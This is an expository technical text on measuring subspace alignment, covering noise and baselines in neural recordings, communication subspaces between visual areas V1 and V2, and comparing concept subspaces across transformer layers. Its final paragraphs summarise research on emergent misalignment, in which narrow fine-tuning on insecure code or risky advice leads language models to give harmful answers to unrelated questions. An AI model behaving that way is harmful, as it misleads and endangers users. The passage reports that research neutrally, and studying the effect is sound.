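Noise with the same structure in both data sets can make unrelated activity look aligned. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 rise and fall together in A, with a variance of 4 along their common direction, while neurons 3 and 4 do the same in B. Neuron 5 is noisy in both, with a variance of 9. With k = 1, neuron 5's axis is the leading component of both data sets, so the index is 1, even though the coordinated activity in A is perpendicular to that in B.

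Averaging over ten trials would reduce neuron 5's noise variance to 0.9, so the coordinated activity would again supply the leading components and the index would drop to 0. Taking A and B from separate trials would not help here, because neuron 5 would be equally noisy in both. *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning* instead compared only shared variance, the part that neurons have in common, which excludes noise private to one neuron.

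Using separate trials is the right remedy when the same noise enters both data sets. For example, an analyst might estimate the baseline firing for each of eight reach directions from a few trials, then subtract it from both preparatory and movement activity. Errors in the baselines then add the same patterns to both. Estimating the baselines for the two periods from different trials removes this artificial similarity.

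Fluctuations across the whole population need a further step. The sleep study removed them, after scaling each neuron to a variance of 1, by computing

X′ = X − X u uᵀ, where u = (1, 1, …, 1) / √N

This removes all of the fluctuation only if every neuron follows it equally. If half the neurons follow it equally and the other half ignore it, its squared cosine with u is ½, so half its variance remains. The study's recordings contain both "choristers", neurons closely tied to the population's activity, and "soloists", which are largely independent of it. The correction therefore probably left some of the common fluctuation in the data.

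A response common to all conditions can have the same effect, as in the earlier example with a variance of 90. *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching* subtracted the mean of two reach directions at every time point. With only two directions, the remaining patterns are equal and opposite, so the subspaces describe only how activity differs between the two reaches.

Selection is another source of false differences. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* examined whether two memory subspaces rotated between two delay periods. The researchers used half the data to label the subspaces as rotated or unrotated, according to their alignment indices, and the other half to measure the indices again. If they had used the same half for both steps, noise alone would have created a gap between the rotated and unrotated subspaces. For example, if both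 true values were 0.5 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.1, the higher measurement would exceed the lower by 0.11 on average.

### Placing a value between baseline and ceiling

The same raw similarity can be low in one recording and as high as possible in another. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* correlated brain-imaging patterns from even and odd runs of an experiment. In one region, the correlation was 0.10 for the same stimulus and 0.04 for different stimuli. In another, the values were 0.04 and about 0. The same-stimulus correlation is the ceiling, so 0.04 is 40% of the ceiling in the first region and equal to it in the second.

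Unrelated subspaces usually have an alignment index above 0, so a rescaled index needs both reference values:

rescaled index = (observed − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The rescaled index is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the ceiling. If the observed index is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.81, the rescaled index is 0.42 with the covariance-matched baseline of 0.45, but 0.73 with the uniform baseline of 0.02. A rescaled value therefore means little unless the paper states which baseline it used. The observed index, baseline and ceiling should also all use the same k, direction of comparison, preprocessing and amount of data.

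The ratio becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. This can happen because there are few trials, or because activity has so few dimensions that even random subspaces capture most of it. If the three numbers have independent errors of standard deviation σ, and r is the rescaled index, its own error is approximately

σ √(1 + r² + (1 − r)²) / (ceiling − baseline)

With σ = 0.03, the value of 0.42 has an error of about 0.10. If the baseline were 0.45, the ceiling 0.50 and the observed index 0.48, the rescaled index would be 0.6 with an error of about 0.7, too large for it to be useful. In the brain-imaging example, the ceiling of 0.10 has an uncertainty of ±0.05. The 40% would become 80% if the ceiling were 0.05, and 27% if it were 0.15.

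Values below the baseline are also awkward to rescale. With a baseline of 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.81, an index of 0 becomes −1.25, and a lower ceiling would make it more negative even if the observed alignment stayed the same. For activity as separate as preparation and movement in motor cortex, the raw index, reported with the baseline and ceiling, is easier to interpret.

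## Communication subspaces in visual cortex

An alignment index gives the most weight to the directions along which a population's activity varies most, but a target area may depend on directions along which activity varies much less. With simultaneous recordings from two areas, researchers can look for the relevant directions by predicting one area's activity from the other's through a limited number of dimensions, usually with reduced-rank regression. The source-area directions used in the prediction form the communication subspace.

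Much of the evidence comes from V1 and V2, two neighbouring areas of the monkey brain. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical stage of vision, and V2 depends on input from V1.

### Reduced-rank regression in three steps

Let X hold the activity of m source neurons, with one row per time window, and let Y hold the activity of n target neurons in the same windows. A linear prediction of Y is XW, where W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. For 111 neurons in V1 and 37 in V2, W has 4,107 entries. Reduced-rank regression requires W to have rank r, which means that

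W = UVᵀ, where U has m rows, V has n rows and both have r columns.

The prediction then depends on the source only through r numbers. With r = 4, the model for the same two populations has only 576 free parameters.

Wu and Pillow give the calculation in three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary least-squares regression, W₀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.
2. Find the first r principal components of the prediction XW₀, and use them as the columns of V.
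3. Project the weights onto these components, W = W₀VVᵀ.

The columns of U = W₀V span the communication subspace. Source activity perpendicular to this subspace has no effect on the prediction, so researchers call those directions "private dimensions". The predicted activity of the target population varies along the columns of V.

These steps give the smallest possible error for a given rank because the error splits into two parts:

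‖Y − XW‖² = ‖Y − XW₀‖² + ‖XW₀ − XW‖²

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The split works because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every source neuron. The first part doesn't depend on W. The second is smallest when XW is the best rank-r approximation of XW₀, which its principal components provide.

A private dimension can still be correlated with the target, because "private" means only that the dimension adds nothing to the prediction once the rest of the source activity is known. Suppose source neurons 1 and 2 each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the target neuron has the same activity as neuron 1. Neuron 2 gets a weight of zero, so its axis is private, but on its own it would predict 64% of the target's variance.

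### Why other methods find other dimensions

Several simpler methods also reduce the link between two areas to a few dimensions. One keeps only the largest components of the singular value decomposition of the least-squares weights. Principal component regression predicts the target's activity from the source's leading principal components. Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of directions, one in each area, along which activity is most strongly correlated.

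To see how they differ, suppose the source has four independent directions, each linked to its own direction in the target. The variance that a link carries to the target is the source variance times the weight squared. The target also has variance that the source doesn't explain. If each method may keep only one dimension, all four choose differently:

| Source axis | Source variance | Weight | Variance carried to target | Unexplained target variance | Squared correlation | Method that chooses this axis |
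|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | principal component regression |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | truncated weights |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 | reduced-rank regression |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | canonical correlation |

Of these four methods, only reduced-rank regression finds the axis that explains the most variance in the target. Truncating the regression weights does not account for how much the source varies along each direction. Principal component regression selects dimensions by source variance alone. Canonical correlation can find strongly correlated dimensions that account for little of the target's activity.

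The methods agree in special cases. Truncation gives the same result as reduced-rank regression if the source varies equally in all directions. Wu and Pillow show that canonical correlation also gives this result if the target's activity has been whitened, so that it varies equally in all directions. Principal component regression works as well as reduced-rank regression if the source's largest fluctuations are also the ones that best predict the target.

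### Choosing the rank

Analysts usually choose the rank r by cross-validation. They fit the model to nine tenths of the data, measure R² on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has been tested. R² rises with r, then levels off or falls once extra dimensions fit only noise. Analysts can then take either the rank with the highest R² or the smallest rank whose R² is within one standard error of the highest. The second option gives a steadier count but drops weak dimensions.

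The count also depends on how well the analyst can estimate the weights. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, changes only the first step:

W₀ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wu and Pillow tried this on one session with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons. Cross-validation favoured λ = 5,000, and the penalty improved predictions at every rank from 1 to 10, especially the higher ones. The best rank moved from 4 to 7. Overfitting had hidden the weaker dimensions, so a low rank from a noisy recording is better read as a lower limit on the number of dimensions involved.

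Wu and Pillow also suggest computing the participation ratio of the predicted activity. Suppose a rank-10 model has 95% of its predicted variance spread evenly over two dimensions and 5% spread evenly over the other eight. Its participation ratio is about 2.2, which describes the link better than the rank does.

### Fewer dimensions between areas than within one

Reduced-rank regression became common in neuroscience after *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* (Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues, 2019) applied it to recordings of 88 to 159 neurons in V1 and 24 to 37 in V2. The recordings came from anaesthetised monkeys viewing drifting gratings (striped patterns). The figures below come from the doctoral thesis behind the paper, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018), which describes the analysis in detail.

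The analysis used spike counts in 100-millisecond windows from 400 trials for each grating orientation. For each neuron, the researchers subtracted the average response at each moment, leaving only trial-to-trial fluctuations. They analysed each orientation separately.

A small number of predictive dimensions would mean little without a comparison, because any noisy recording of a few dozen neurons might give a small number. The researchers therefore split the V1 neurons into a source group and a target group. The target group matched the V2 population in size and in its distribution of firing rates. They then used the same source neurons to predict both targets:

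| | Target group in V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variability predicted from the source group | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Predictive dimensions needed | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Dimensions of the target's own shared activity | 3.7 | 5.0 |

The source group predicted V2 at least as well as it predicted other V1 neurons, so the lower number of dimensions doesn't reflect a weaker link to V2. With only a few dimensions, the low-rank model predicted 15.0% of V2's variability, nearly as much as the 15.2% predicted by a full regression.

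The bottom row rules out the possibility that few dimensions predict V2 only because V2's own activity has few dimensions. If all V2 neurons fluctuated together, one dimension would be enough to predict them, however rich the connection with V1. Semedo used factor analysis, which separates fluctuations that neurons share from noise private to each neuron, and found that V2's shared activity had more dimensions than that of the V1 target group. The number of dimensions needed to predict the V1 target group was close to the number in its shared activity, but for V2 it was less than half.

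Two simulations suggest that predicting about 15% of the variability is reasonable. In the first, the target followed the recorded V1 activity exactly, apart from randomness in its spikes. The regression performed 95% as well on recorded V1 targets as on these simulated ones, and 70% as well on V2 targets. The second simulation had no noise, but the regression used only some of the source neurons. It predicted 19% of the variability with 100 of 1,000 source neurons, and 11% with 100 of 5,000.

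Several checks support the difference between V1 and V2:

- **A few predictable neurons.** Two dimensions might have described only two or three V2 neurons. After Semedo removed the three best-predicted neurons from each data set, the average was still 2.2.
- **Position in the visual field.** Each visual neuron responds to a small patch of the scene, its receptive field. On average, the centres of the V1 source and target groups' receptive fields were closer together (0.17°) than those of V1 and V2 (0.58°). In sessions where the two distances were similar, V2 needed 2.6 dimensions and the V1 group 4.0.
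- **Amount of data.** With only 100 trials, Semedo could find just one predictive dimension for either target. The gap between the targets grew as he added trials, which is the opposite of what one would expect if noise had produced it.

The comparison between targets is therefore more convincing than the figure of 2.2. For example, Wu and Pillow's reanalysis gave a count of 7, using a ridge penalty and the rank with the highest R², whereas Semedo used the smallest rank within one standard error of the highest R². Wu and Pillow did not report the same calculation for a V1 target group, so it is unclear whether the penalty would widen or narrow the gap between targets.

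*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* has since reproduced the pattern with a theoretical model based on normalization, in which the pooled activity of many neurons scales down each neuron's response. With 30 neurons sampled from each population, the model's V1–V2 link has fewer dimensions than its link within V1. The agreement is qualitative, but it shows that such a circuit can produce the effect.

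### Large fluctuations and predictive ones

Semedo and colleagues also found that the V1 patterns that best predicted V2 differed from V1's largest shared fluctuations. Principal component regression with only a few components would therefore have missed some of the V1 activity that predicted V2.

An alignment index between V1 activity in two conditions could miss a change in which V1 activity predicts V2. Suppose V1's two largest fluctuations are the same in both conditions, but a different lower-variance direction predicts V2 activity in each. With k = 2, the index would be close to 1 even though V2 depends on different V1 activity. If instead the largest fluctuations changed and the predictive direction stayed the same, the index could fall sharply even though the link between V1 and V2 had not changed.

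The difference between large and predictive activity might let an area send different signals to different places. In the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), Byron Yu, who took part in the study, suggests that V1 could use separate subspaces for different downstream areas. If V2 depended on activity along axis 1 and another area on activity along axis 2, V1 could influence either one without affecting the other, and activity along axis 3 would affect neither. Similarly, output-null activity in motor cortex lies along axes that do not affect the muscles.

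V2 and the V1 target group depended on different dimensions of the source, which fits this idea. In awake monkeys, Semedo and colleagues found a similar low-dimensional link between V1 and V4, an area further along the visual pathway. Such a subspace could support selective routing, but showing that the brain uses it this way would require evidence that activity moves into or out of the subspace when the brain needs to send or withhold a signal.

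### Three measures of how communication relates to variance

Wu and Pillow propose three measures to describe how a communication subspace relates to the activity in both areas. The input alignment index measures whether communication uses the source's large or small fluctuations. Let C_X be the covariance matrix of the source. The variance that the channel carries is

raw = tr(WᵀC_XW)

This is the numerator of the motor-cortex index with the regression weights in place of perpendicular unit directions. The channel would carry the most variance if its strongest weights lay along the source's largest principal components, and the least if they lay along the smallest. With s₁, s₂ and so on as the singular values of W, and λ₁ to λₘ as the source's eigenvalues, both in decreasing order,

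max = s₁²λ₁ + s₂²λ₂ + … + sᵣ²λᵣ

min = s₁²λₘ + s₂²λₘ₋₁ + … + sᵣ²λₘ₋ᵣ₊₁

input alignment index = (raw − min) / (max − min)

Suppose the source has variances of 8, 4, 2 and 1 along four axes, and a single channel with a weight of 1 starts from the second axis. The channel carries 4 units of variance and could have carried between 1 and 8 units. The index is (4 − 1)/(8 − 1), or 0.43.

An index of 0.43 is close to chance. A randomly oriented channel carries the average variance of the four axes, 3.75, which gives an index of 0.39. The chance level depends on the population, as it does for the motor-cortex index. If one of 100 axes had a variance of 50 and the others had a variance of 1, a random channel would have an index of only 0.01.

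The weights can matter as much as the subspace. Suppose a source has variances 8, 4, 2 and 1 along its four axes, and two channels start from axes 1 and 4. If the weights are 2 on axis 1 and 1 on axis 4, the channels carry 33 units, in a possible range of 6 to 36, so the index is 0.9. If the weights are swapped, the channels carry 12 units and the index is 0.2. The communication subspace is the same in both cases, so the motor-cortex index, which treats its directions equally, would be 0.75 either way.

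The communication fraction measures how much of the target's activity the source explains:

communication fraction = tr(WᵀC_XW) / tr(C_Y)

where C_Y is the target's covariance matrix. In the single-channel example, let the target have variances of 20, 10, 6 and 4. The total is 40 and the channel delivers 4 units, so the communication fraction is 0.10.

Overfitting inflates this fraction on the data used for the fit. With 111 source neurons and 1,000 independent samples, an ordinary regression would appear to explain about 11% of an unrelated target, so a fraction of 0.10 is meaningful only if the model also predicts held-out data.

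The output alignment index measures whether the signal arrives along the target's large or small fluctuations. Let μⱼ be the target's variance along its j-th principal component, and let γⱼ be the part of that variance that comes through the channel. The raw score is

γ₁μ₁ + γ₂μ₂ + … + γₙμₙ

Rotating the channel's output would change the target's covariance, so the maximum and minimum can't come from imagined rotations as they did for the source. Wu and Pillow instead redistribute the same total communicated variance among the target's components, giving no component more variance than it has. They fill the largest components first for the maximum and the smallest first for the minimum. The index is again (raw − min)/(max − min).

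If the 4 units arrive on the third axis, the raw score is 4 × 6, or 24. The maximum is 4 × 20, or 80, and the minimum is 4 × 4, or 16. The output alignment index is therefore (24 − 16)/(80 − 16), or 0.125. A signal that supplied 10% of the variance on every target axis would have an index of 0.61. So this channel draws on a fairly strong direction of the source and delivers a tenth of the target's variance along one of the target's weaker directions, and none of the three numbers behind this description can be calculated from the other two.

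### Attention and the direction of signalling

The brain might route signals through communication subspaces by changing either the subspace or how strongly the target follows activity within it. Researchers can use attention to test this, because it changes how much a stimulus influences behaviour. In 2021, Srinath, Ruff and Cohen reported that attention improved the flow of information between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace.

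Such a result could occur in the example if attention raised the channel's weight from 1 to 1.5. The variance the channel delivered would rise from 4 to 9 units, and the communication fraction would rise from 0.10 to 0.20 if the rest of the target's activity were unchanged. The input alignment index would stay at 0.43, because the channel would still start from the same axis.

Feedforward signals, from V1 to later areas, and feedback signals, in the opposite direction, seem to involve different subspaces. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity*, Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) compared the two using V1–V2 recordings from three anaesthetised monkeys and V1–V4 recordings from two awake ones. They chose canonical correlation analysis because it treats both areas alike, whereas reduced-rank regression treats one as the source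 and the other as the target. They then shifted one area's time window relative to the other's to see which area's activity came first.

Shortly after a grating appeared, V1 activity was most strongly correlated with V2 activity a few milliseconds later. After the grating disappeared, V2 tended to lead. The researchers took the directions found in one period and measured how much correlation between the areas they captured in another, relative to the amount captured by that period's own directions. A value of 1 would mean that both sets of directions captured the same amount.

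| V1–V2 directions taken from | Early in the stimulus | Middle | Late | After the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early in the stimulus | – | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| late in the stimulus | 0.64 | 0.94 | – | 0.45 |
| after the stimulus | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | – |

The value of 0.94 between the middle and late parts of the stimulus shows that the method can recover nearly the same directions when the link is stable, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the low values elsewhere. The researchers also designed the comparison to ignore changes in activity within either area. As in the reaching experiments, they found no separate groups of neurons for the two kinds of activity.

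Semedo and colleagues conclude that feedforward and feedback signals use separate channels, which would let feedback reach V1 without directly altering the activity that V1 passes on. The evidence that the subspaces differ between periods is strong, but the evidence linking them to signal direction is weaker. Their measure of direction is the difference between the feedforward and feedback sides of the correlation curve, divided by their sum. After the stimulus, it averaged −0.040 for V1 and V2, a split of 48% to 52%. The most one-sided average for V1 and V4 was 0.088, or 54% to 46%. Both kinds of signal were probably present throughout, so each subspace describes a period in which one of them was slightly stronger.

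In a larger study in mice, MacDowell and colleagues looked beyond pairs of areas by combining imaging across the whole cortex with electrode recordings from eight brain regions. They found that different dimensions of activity within one region were linked to different networks of other regions. These networks overlapped, and a region could interact with several at once. Selective routing would need this arrangement, although the links were again statistical.

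### Common input and cause

Wu and Pillow consider the term "communication subspace" misleading, because regression can't show that a signal passes from one area to the other. Suppose a third area sends the same signal, with a variance of 4, to one neuron in V1 and one in V2, and each neuron adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The V1 neuron then predicts 64% of the V2 neuron's variance, although the two aren't connected. Signals from V2 to V1 would also produce a good prediction, because a correlation has no direction.

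The comparison with the V1 target group addresses part of this objection. An influence that affected all neurons equally, such as a change in the depth of anaesthesia, could not easily explain why the V1 and V2 targets needed different numbers of dimensions. Common input that reaches V1 and V2 differently could still explain it.

The 2022 study gives three further reasons to believe that V1 drives V2 directly, at least soon after a stimulus appears:

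- The electrodes were in the output layers of V1 and the input layers of V2.
- V1 led V2 by two to three milliseconds, which matches the travel time between the areas.
- The sharp early peak in the correlation vanished when the receptive fields of the two populations were several degrees apart, as one would expect from the precise layout of the feedforward connections.

These arguments support a direct link well, but they apply less well to the original communication subspace. It was estimated from spike counts over 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for signals to travel in both directions many times. The fast peak and the slower fluctuations may also involve different V1 activity.

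Another difficulty is that a communication subspace, like an alignment index, can change depending on what researchers subtract from the activity. Semedo and colleagues subtracted each neuron's average response to the stimulus, so their subspace describes only departures from that average.

Wu and Pillow say that subtracting the average responses makes sense if stimulus information reaches the target by another route. If it travels through the source, subtraction removes part of the communication being studied. But leaving the averages in can make two areas appear linked when they merely respond to the same stimulus, so neither choice is safe in general. Semedo found that the subspace identified from fluctuations also captured a significant portion of the variability that the stimulus produced.

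Semedo analyzed each orientation separately, which leaves open how many dimensions V1 and V2 communicate through in total. If each of eight orientations used two dimensions and none of them overlapped, the total would be 16. Semedo tested for overlap by using the subspace for one orientation to predict responses to another. Even when the two gratings were at right angles, the prediction was roughly 75% as accurate as one made with the grating's own subspace. The subspaces therefore overlapped heavily, but the total number of dimensions was probably higher than the count for any one orientation.

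Interfering with one area can directly test whether it influences another. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced either V1 or LM, a higher visual area, in mice while recording from the other. Each area affected the other, and the set of affected neurons changed within a tenth of a second. When the stimulus predicted a reward, the influence of LM on V1 changed even faster and altered the geometry of V1's activity. These rapid changes suggest that a subspace estimated from a long recording may average over several short-lived ones.

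Silencing an area removes all of its output, so it can't show which directions of activity mattered. A test of the communication subspace would change V1 activity by the same amount along a predictive direction and along a private one. If the subspace describes a causal link, only the change along the predictive direction should have much effect on V2.

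## Comparing concept subspaces across the layers of a network

The layers of a transformer share the coordinates of the residual stream, so an analyst can test whether the directions that separate the months of the year at layer 10 still separate them at layer 20. An alignment index cannot directly compare activity in brain areas V1 and V2 in this way, because they contain different neurons.

No published study appears to have applied the motor-cortex index to concept subspaces across the layers of a language model. The procedure below adapts the index from the reaching experiments. Several teams have made related measurements in artificial networks, most using only principal angles. Their results show where the adaptation needs care.

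### From prompts to an index

A comparison of two layers takes seven steps:

1. Write a set of sentence templates, fill each one with every value of the concept, and record the residual-stream vector at the same token of every sentence, at both layers.
2. Divide the templates at random into two halves.
3. In each half and at each layer, average the vectors for each concept value, then subtract the mean of these averages.
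4. Find the covariance matrix of the centred averages and its first k principal components.
5. Compute the index in both directions, taking one layer's averages from one half of the templates and the other layer's from the other half.
6. Compute the index between the two halves at a single layer, which gives the same-subspace ceiling, and the index for covariance-matched random subspaces, which gives the baseline.
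7. Repeat the comparison with an unrelated concept at one of the layers, and fit a linear map from one layer's averages to the other's.

Twelve months in 40 templates give 480 vectors per layer, and averaging over templates reduces these to twelve, one per month. Every month appears in every template, so subtracting the mean removes anything a template adds equally to all twelve.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used a slightly different method on small transformers trained on artificial data. They varied one hidden variable while holding the others fixed, centred the resulting vectors, and repeated this for many fixed settings. They then pooled all the centred vectors instead of averaging them. Pooling keeps variation that appears only in particular contexts, so it suits a concept whose effect depends on context. This extra variation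 can give the subspace more dimensions than the variable needs. In theory each of their five variables needed two dimensions, but two of them needed four to capture 95% of the variance. Averaging suits a concept that shifts the vectors in the same way in every sentence.

For a concept with n values, such as the weekdays, k is at most n − 1. A yes-or-no concept has k = 1, so the index is cos²θ in both directions and weighting by variance has no effect.

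A language model has no trial-to-trial noise, because the same sentence always gives the same vector, but the averages still depend on which templates the analyst wrote. A sentence about skiing may affect the vector for January differently from the vector for July, and a little of this effect stays in the averages. The residual stream carries it to later layers, so using the same templates for both layers would raise the index. Step 5 prevents this.

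The unrelated concept should have the same number of values, such as twelve professions. If the months at layer 10 align as well with the professions at layer 20 as with the months at layer 20, both concepts are probably represented along directions that the model uses for many kinds of word.

### Opposite answers from the same angles

Suppose the twelve monthly averages vary along three axes at each layer. Each axis at layer 10 has a partner at layer 20 and is perpendicular to the other two axes there. With invented variances and angles, and k = 3, the calculation is:

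| Axis pair | Variance at layer 10 | Variance at layer 20 | Angle | Squared cosine | Layer 10 variance captured | Layer 20 variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0° | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 60° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | | 1.25 | 6.75 | 1.75 |

The mean squared cosine is 1.25/3, or about 0.42. The index is 0.675 for layer 10's variance in layer 20's subspace and 0.175 for layer 20's variance in layer 10's subspace.

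If the baseline is 0.40 and the ceiling is 0.90 for both indices, the first index is above chance, about halfway to the ceiling, and the second is well below chance. The direction that separates the months most strongly at layer 10 still separates them at layer 20, but the months now differ mainly along a direction that did not separate them at layer 10. The mean squared cosine does not show this change, and neither does the average of the two indices, which is 0.425, close to the baseline.

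The baseline of 0.40 depends on drawing the random subspaces from a broad pool of activity. The axes in the table span only five dimensions, and a random three-dimensional subspace of that space captures 60% of the variance on average. Random subspaces matched to the pooled covariance of these two sets of monthly averages would capture about 70%, so an index of 0.675 would look like chance. Pooling the averages of many concepts at both layers avoids this problem. For a concept with few values, the choice of pool can determine the result, so papers should report which pool they used.

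### Testing for a link between layers

A low index does not establish whether the months keep their arrangement. Both layers in the example have variances of 6, 3 and 1, so the whole set of monthly averages might have rotated, with layer 10's first axis becoming layer 20's third, or layer 20 might arrange the months in a new way. A linear map can distinguish a rotation from a new arrangement.

Fitting the map takes more care than it did for the reaches. With twelve months, three unrelated predictors would account for about 3/11 of the variance, or 0.27. If the analyst used all six dimensions of the seven weekday averages, a map could fit any arrangement perfectly and R² would always be 1. The analyst should therefore use few dimensions relative to the number of values and test the map on values left out of the fit. If a map fitted to eleven months predicts where the twelfth lies at layer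 20, and R² over all twelve such tests is 0.9, then the months have largely kept their relations to one another while the directions representing them have changed.

A general linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others. A rotation preserves every distance between months, so a good fit with a rotation is stronger evidence that their arrangement stayed the same.

A good map is less surprising here than in motor cortex, because the network computes layer 20 from layer 10. But if the analyst records activity at the last token of a sentence, attention at several layers can bring in information about the month from an earlier token. Part of the agreement between the two layers would then come from this common source, much as a third brain area can make V1 and V2 agree.

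### What the residual stream carries forward

Nearby layers in a residual stream tend to align even if the updates are unrelated to the concept, because earlier content stays unless a later update cancels it. In motor cortex, by contrast, preparatory differences between reaches largely disappear before movement.

Start again with monthly variances of 6, 3 and 1 at layer 10. Suppose the layers up to layer 20 leave these untouched and add equal variance along three new perpendicular axes, unrelated to the old ones. With k = 3, the index depends on how much they add:

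| Variance added on each new axis | Layer 10 variance in layer 20's subspace | Layer 20 variance in layer 10's subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.17 |

All of layer 10's content is still present at layer 20 in every row. In the last row, the three new axes have more variance than the old ones and so replace them as the top three components. A low index between layers is therefore weak evidence that the network has removed anything. The unnormalised captured variance, tr(DᵀCD) with D from layer 10 and C from layer 20, is a better guide to removal, and it is 10 in every row.

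Updates can be large in practice. In a single-author preprint on small transformers, *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that residual vectors grew 1.59-fold in length between layers 1 and 6. About 81% of the layer 6 state was content that no rotation of the layer 1 state could supply. These figures describe whole token vectors, and the averages for one concept may change more or less.

The control with professions does not correct for carry-over, because the residual stream carries each month's own representation forward to later layers. An analyst could instead compute each month's update, which is its layer 20 average minus its layer 10 average, and add it to the layer 10 average of a different month. These shuffled vectors keep the carried content and the overall size and directions of the updates, but pair each update with the wrong month. If the real index is lower than the shuffled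 values, the updates probably cancel or redirect some of the concept's earlier variation. If it is higher, they probably reinforce that variation.

The distance between layers matters for the same reason. Layers 10 and 12 will usually align better than layers 10 and 30, whatever the concept, so it makes sense to compare pairs that are the same number of layers apart.

### Very large coordinates

A few residual-stream coordinates can take much larger values than the rest. Centring removes each coordinate's mean across months, but a large coordinate that varies between months by even a modest fraction of its size can still dominate the covariance matrix.

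Suppose the example with the paired axes also had one such coordinate, along which the months vary with a variance of 50 at both layers. The top three components at each layer would then be this coordinate and the axes with variances of 6 and 3. The two index values would change from 0.675 and 0.175 to 0.86 and 0.88. Both would look close to the maximum, and the difference between the two directions would almost disappear. If the model splits only some month names into two tokens, a coordinate that responds to the split could cause this problem without representing anything about months.

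In theory no coordinate of the residual stream is special, because changes to the network's weights can compensate for a rotation of the whole stream. Oskin cites work showing that particular coordinates still become special during training. Researchers attribute this to Adam, a standard optimiser that scales its steps separately for each weight.

Oskin's experiments show how a single large direction can distort a measure of geometry. In one, Oskin trained a network to keep its activity uncorrelated along the axes of a randomly chosen basis. A simple version of the training objective compared the correlated part of the activity with the total. A network could satisfy it by inflating one direction until it dominated the total, without adopting the rest of the basis. Oskin scaled every axis separately to prevent this. As a further check, Oskin removed the five largest directions from the activity,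 and the correlations were still about four times weaker in the chosen basis than in the comparison bases.

The same check would suit a comparison of month subspaces between two layers. The analyst removes the largest coordinates from both layers, recomputes the index, its baseline and its ceiling, and reports the results with and without those coordinates. A milder alternative is to soft-normalise both layers with the same divisors.

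Conclusions about a layer's directions can also depend on whether the analyst records the residual vectors before or after normalisation. In many transformers, each layer rescales the residual vector before using it. In Oskin's experiment, the rescaled vectors followed the chosen basis in all six layers where the objective applied, while the raw vectors followed it most closely in the first three.

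### Measurements that weight by variance

Elsayed and colleagues computed the index for simulated networks in 2016. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* (Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield, 2023) used it to study memory in 30 recurrent networks, each with 200 recurrent units. Each network received two colours, one at each of two locations. After a delay, a cue indicated one of the locations, and after a second delay the network had to report the colour that had appeared there.

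The researchers compared the subspaces for colours at the two locations, taking each from trials where the cue marked that location as relevant. With k = 2, the index averaged 0.26 before the cue and 0.63 after it. With k = 3, the values were 0.30 and 0.64. After the cue, a decoder trained on colours from one location also worked for the other. For colours that the cue marked as irrelevant, the index with k = 2 rose only from 0.26 to 0.32, which was not statistically significant.

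They also compared each location's subspace before and after the cue. The index was 0.60 for one location and 0.28 for the other, so the networks had mostly rotated one subspace to match the other. In monkeys doing an equivalent task, the final geometry was similar, but activity had moved into new dimensions for both locations.

After reducing the data to three dimensions, Piwek and colleagues found that the two planes were about 90° apart before the cue and close to parallel afterwards. But two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line, so even at 90°, with colours spread evenly around each plane, the index would be 0.5. The measured index of 0.26 therefore means that the planes were further apart in the full activity space than in the three-dimensional reduction.

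Their tests compared the index at different stages of the task, which is enough to show that the cue changed the geometry. Whether 0.26 is low in itself depends on the baseline. For 200 units and two-dimensional activity, the uniform baseline is 0.01. If the colours at both locations filled four dimensions evenly, a covariance-matched baseline would be 0.5. The index could be low before the cue even without training, because the two locations had separate input units and untrained networks also kept their colours in perpendicular planes. During training, the planes first became parallel and then separated again.

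Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a related measure on language models with 32 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers asked whether an unrelated prompt changes more like the training prompts if its activation vector lies closer to their main directions. For each evaluation prompt, they computed

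projection fraction = ‖DDᵀ(a − μ)‖ / ‖a − μ‖

where a is the prompt's activation vector before the harmful training, μ is the mean vector of the training prompts, and D contains the first k principal components of the training prompts.

This measure treats variance differently from the alignment index. The fraction is a ratio of lengths, so a value of 0.7 means the subspace holds 49% of the squared length. Its denominator is the vector's whole length, whereas the alignment index divides by the most variance that k directions could capture. The measure also centres evaluation prompts on the mean of the training prompts, so a constant difference between the two kinds of prompt changes its value but not the alignment index.

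At layer 32 of 64, with k = 128 and the vector taken at the prompt's last token, a saturating function of the projection fraction explained about 84% of the variation in how closely each prompt's change followed the training prompts' changes, compared with 3% for random directions. At the last layer, it explained 26%, compared with 4% for random directions. These percentages are averages over three combinations of model, training data and evaluation questions.

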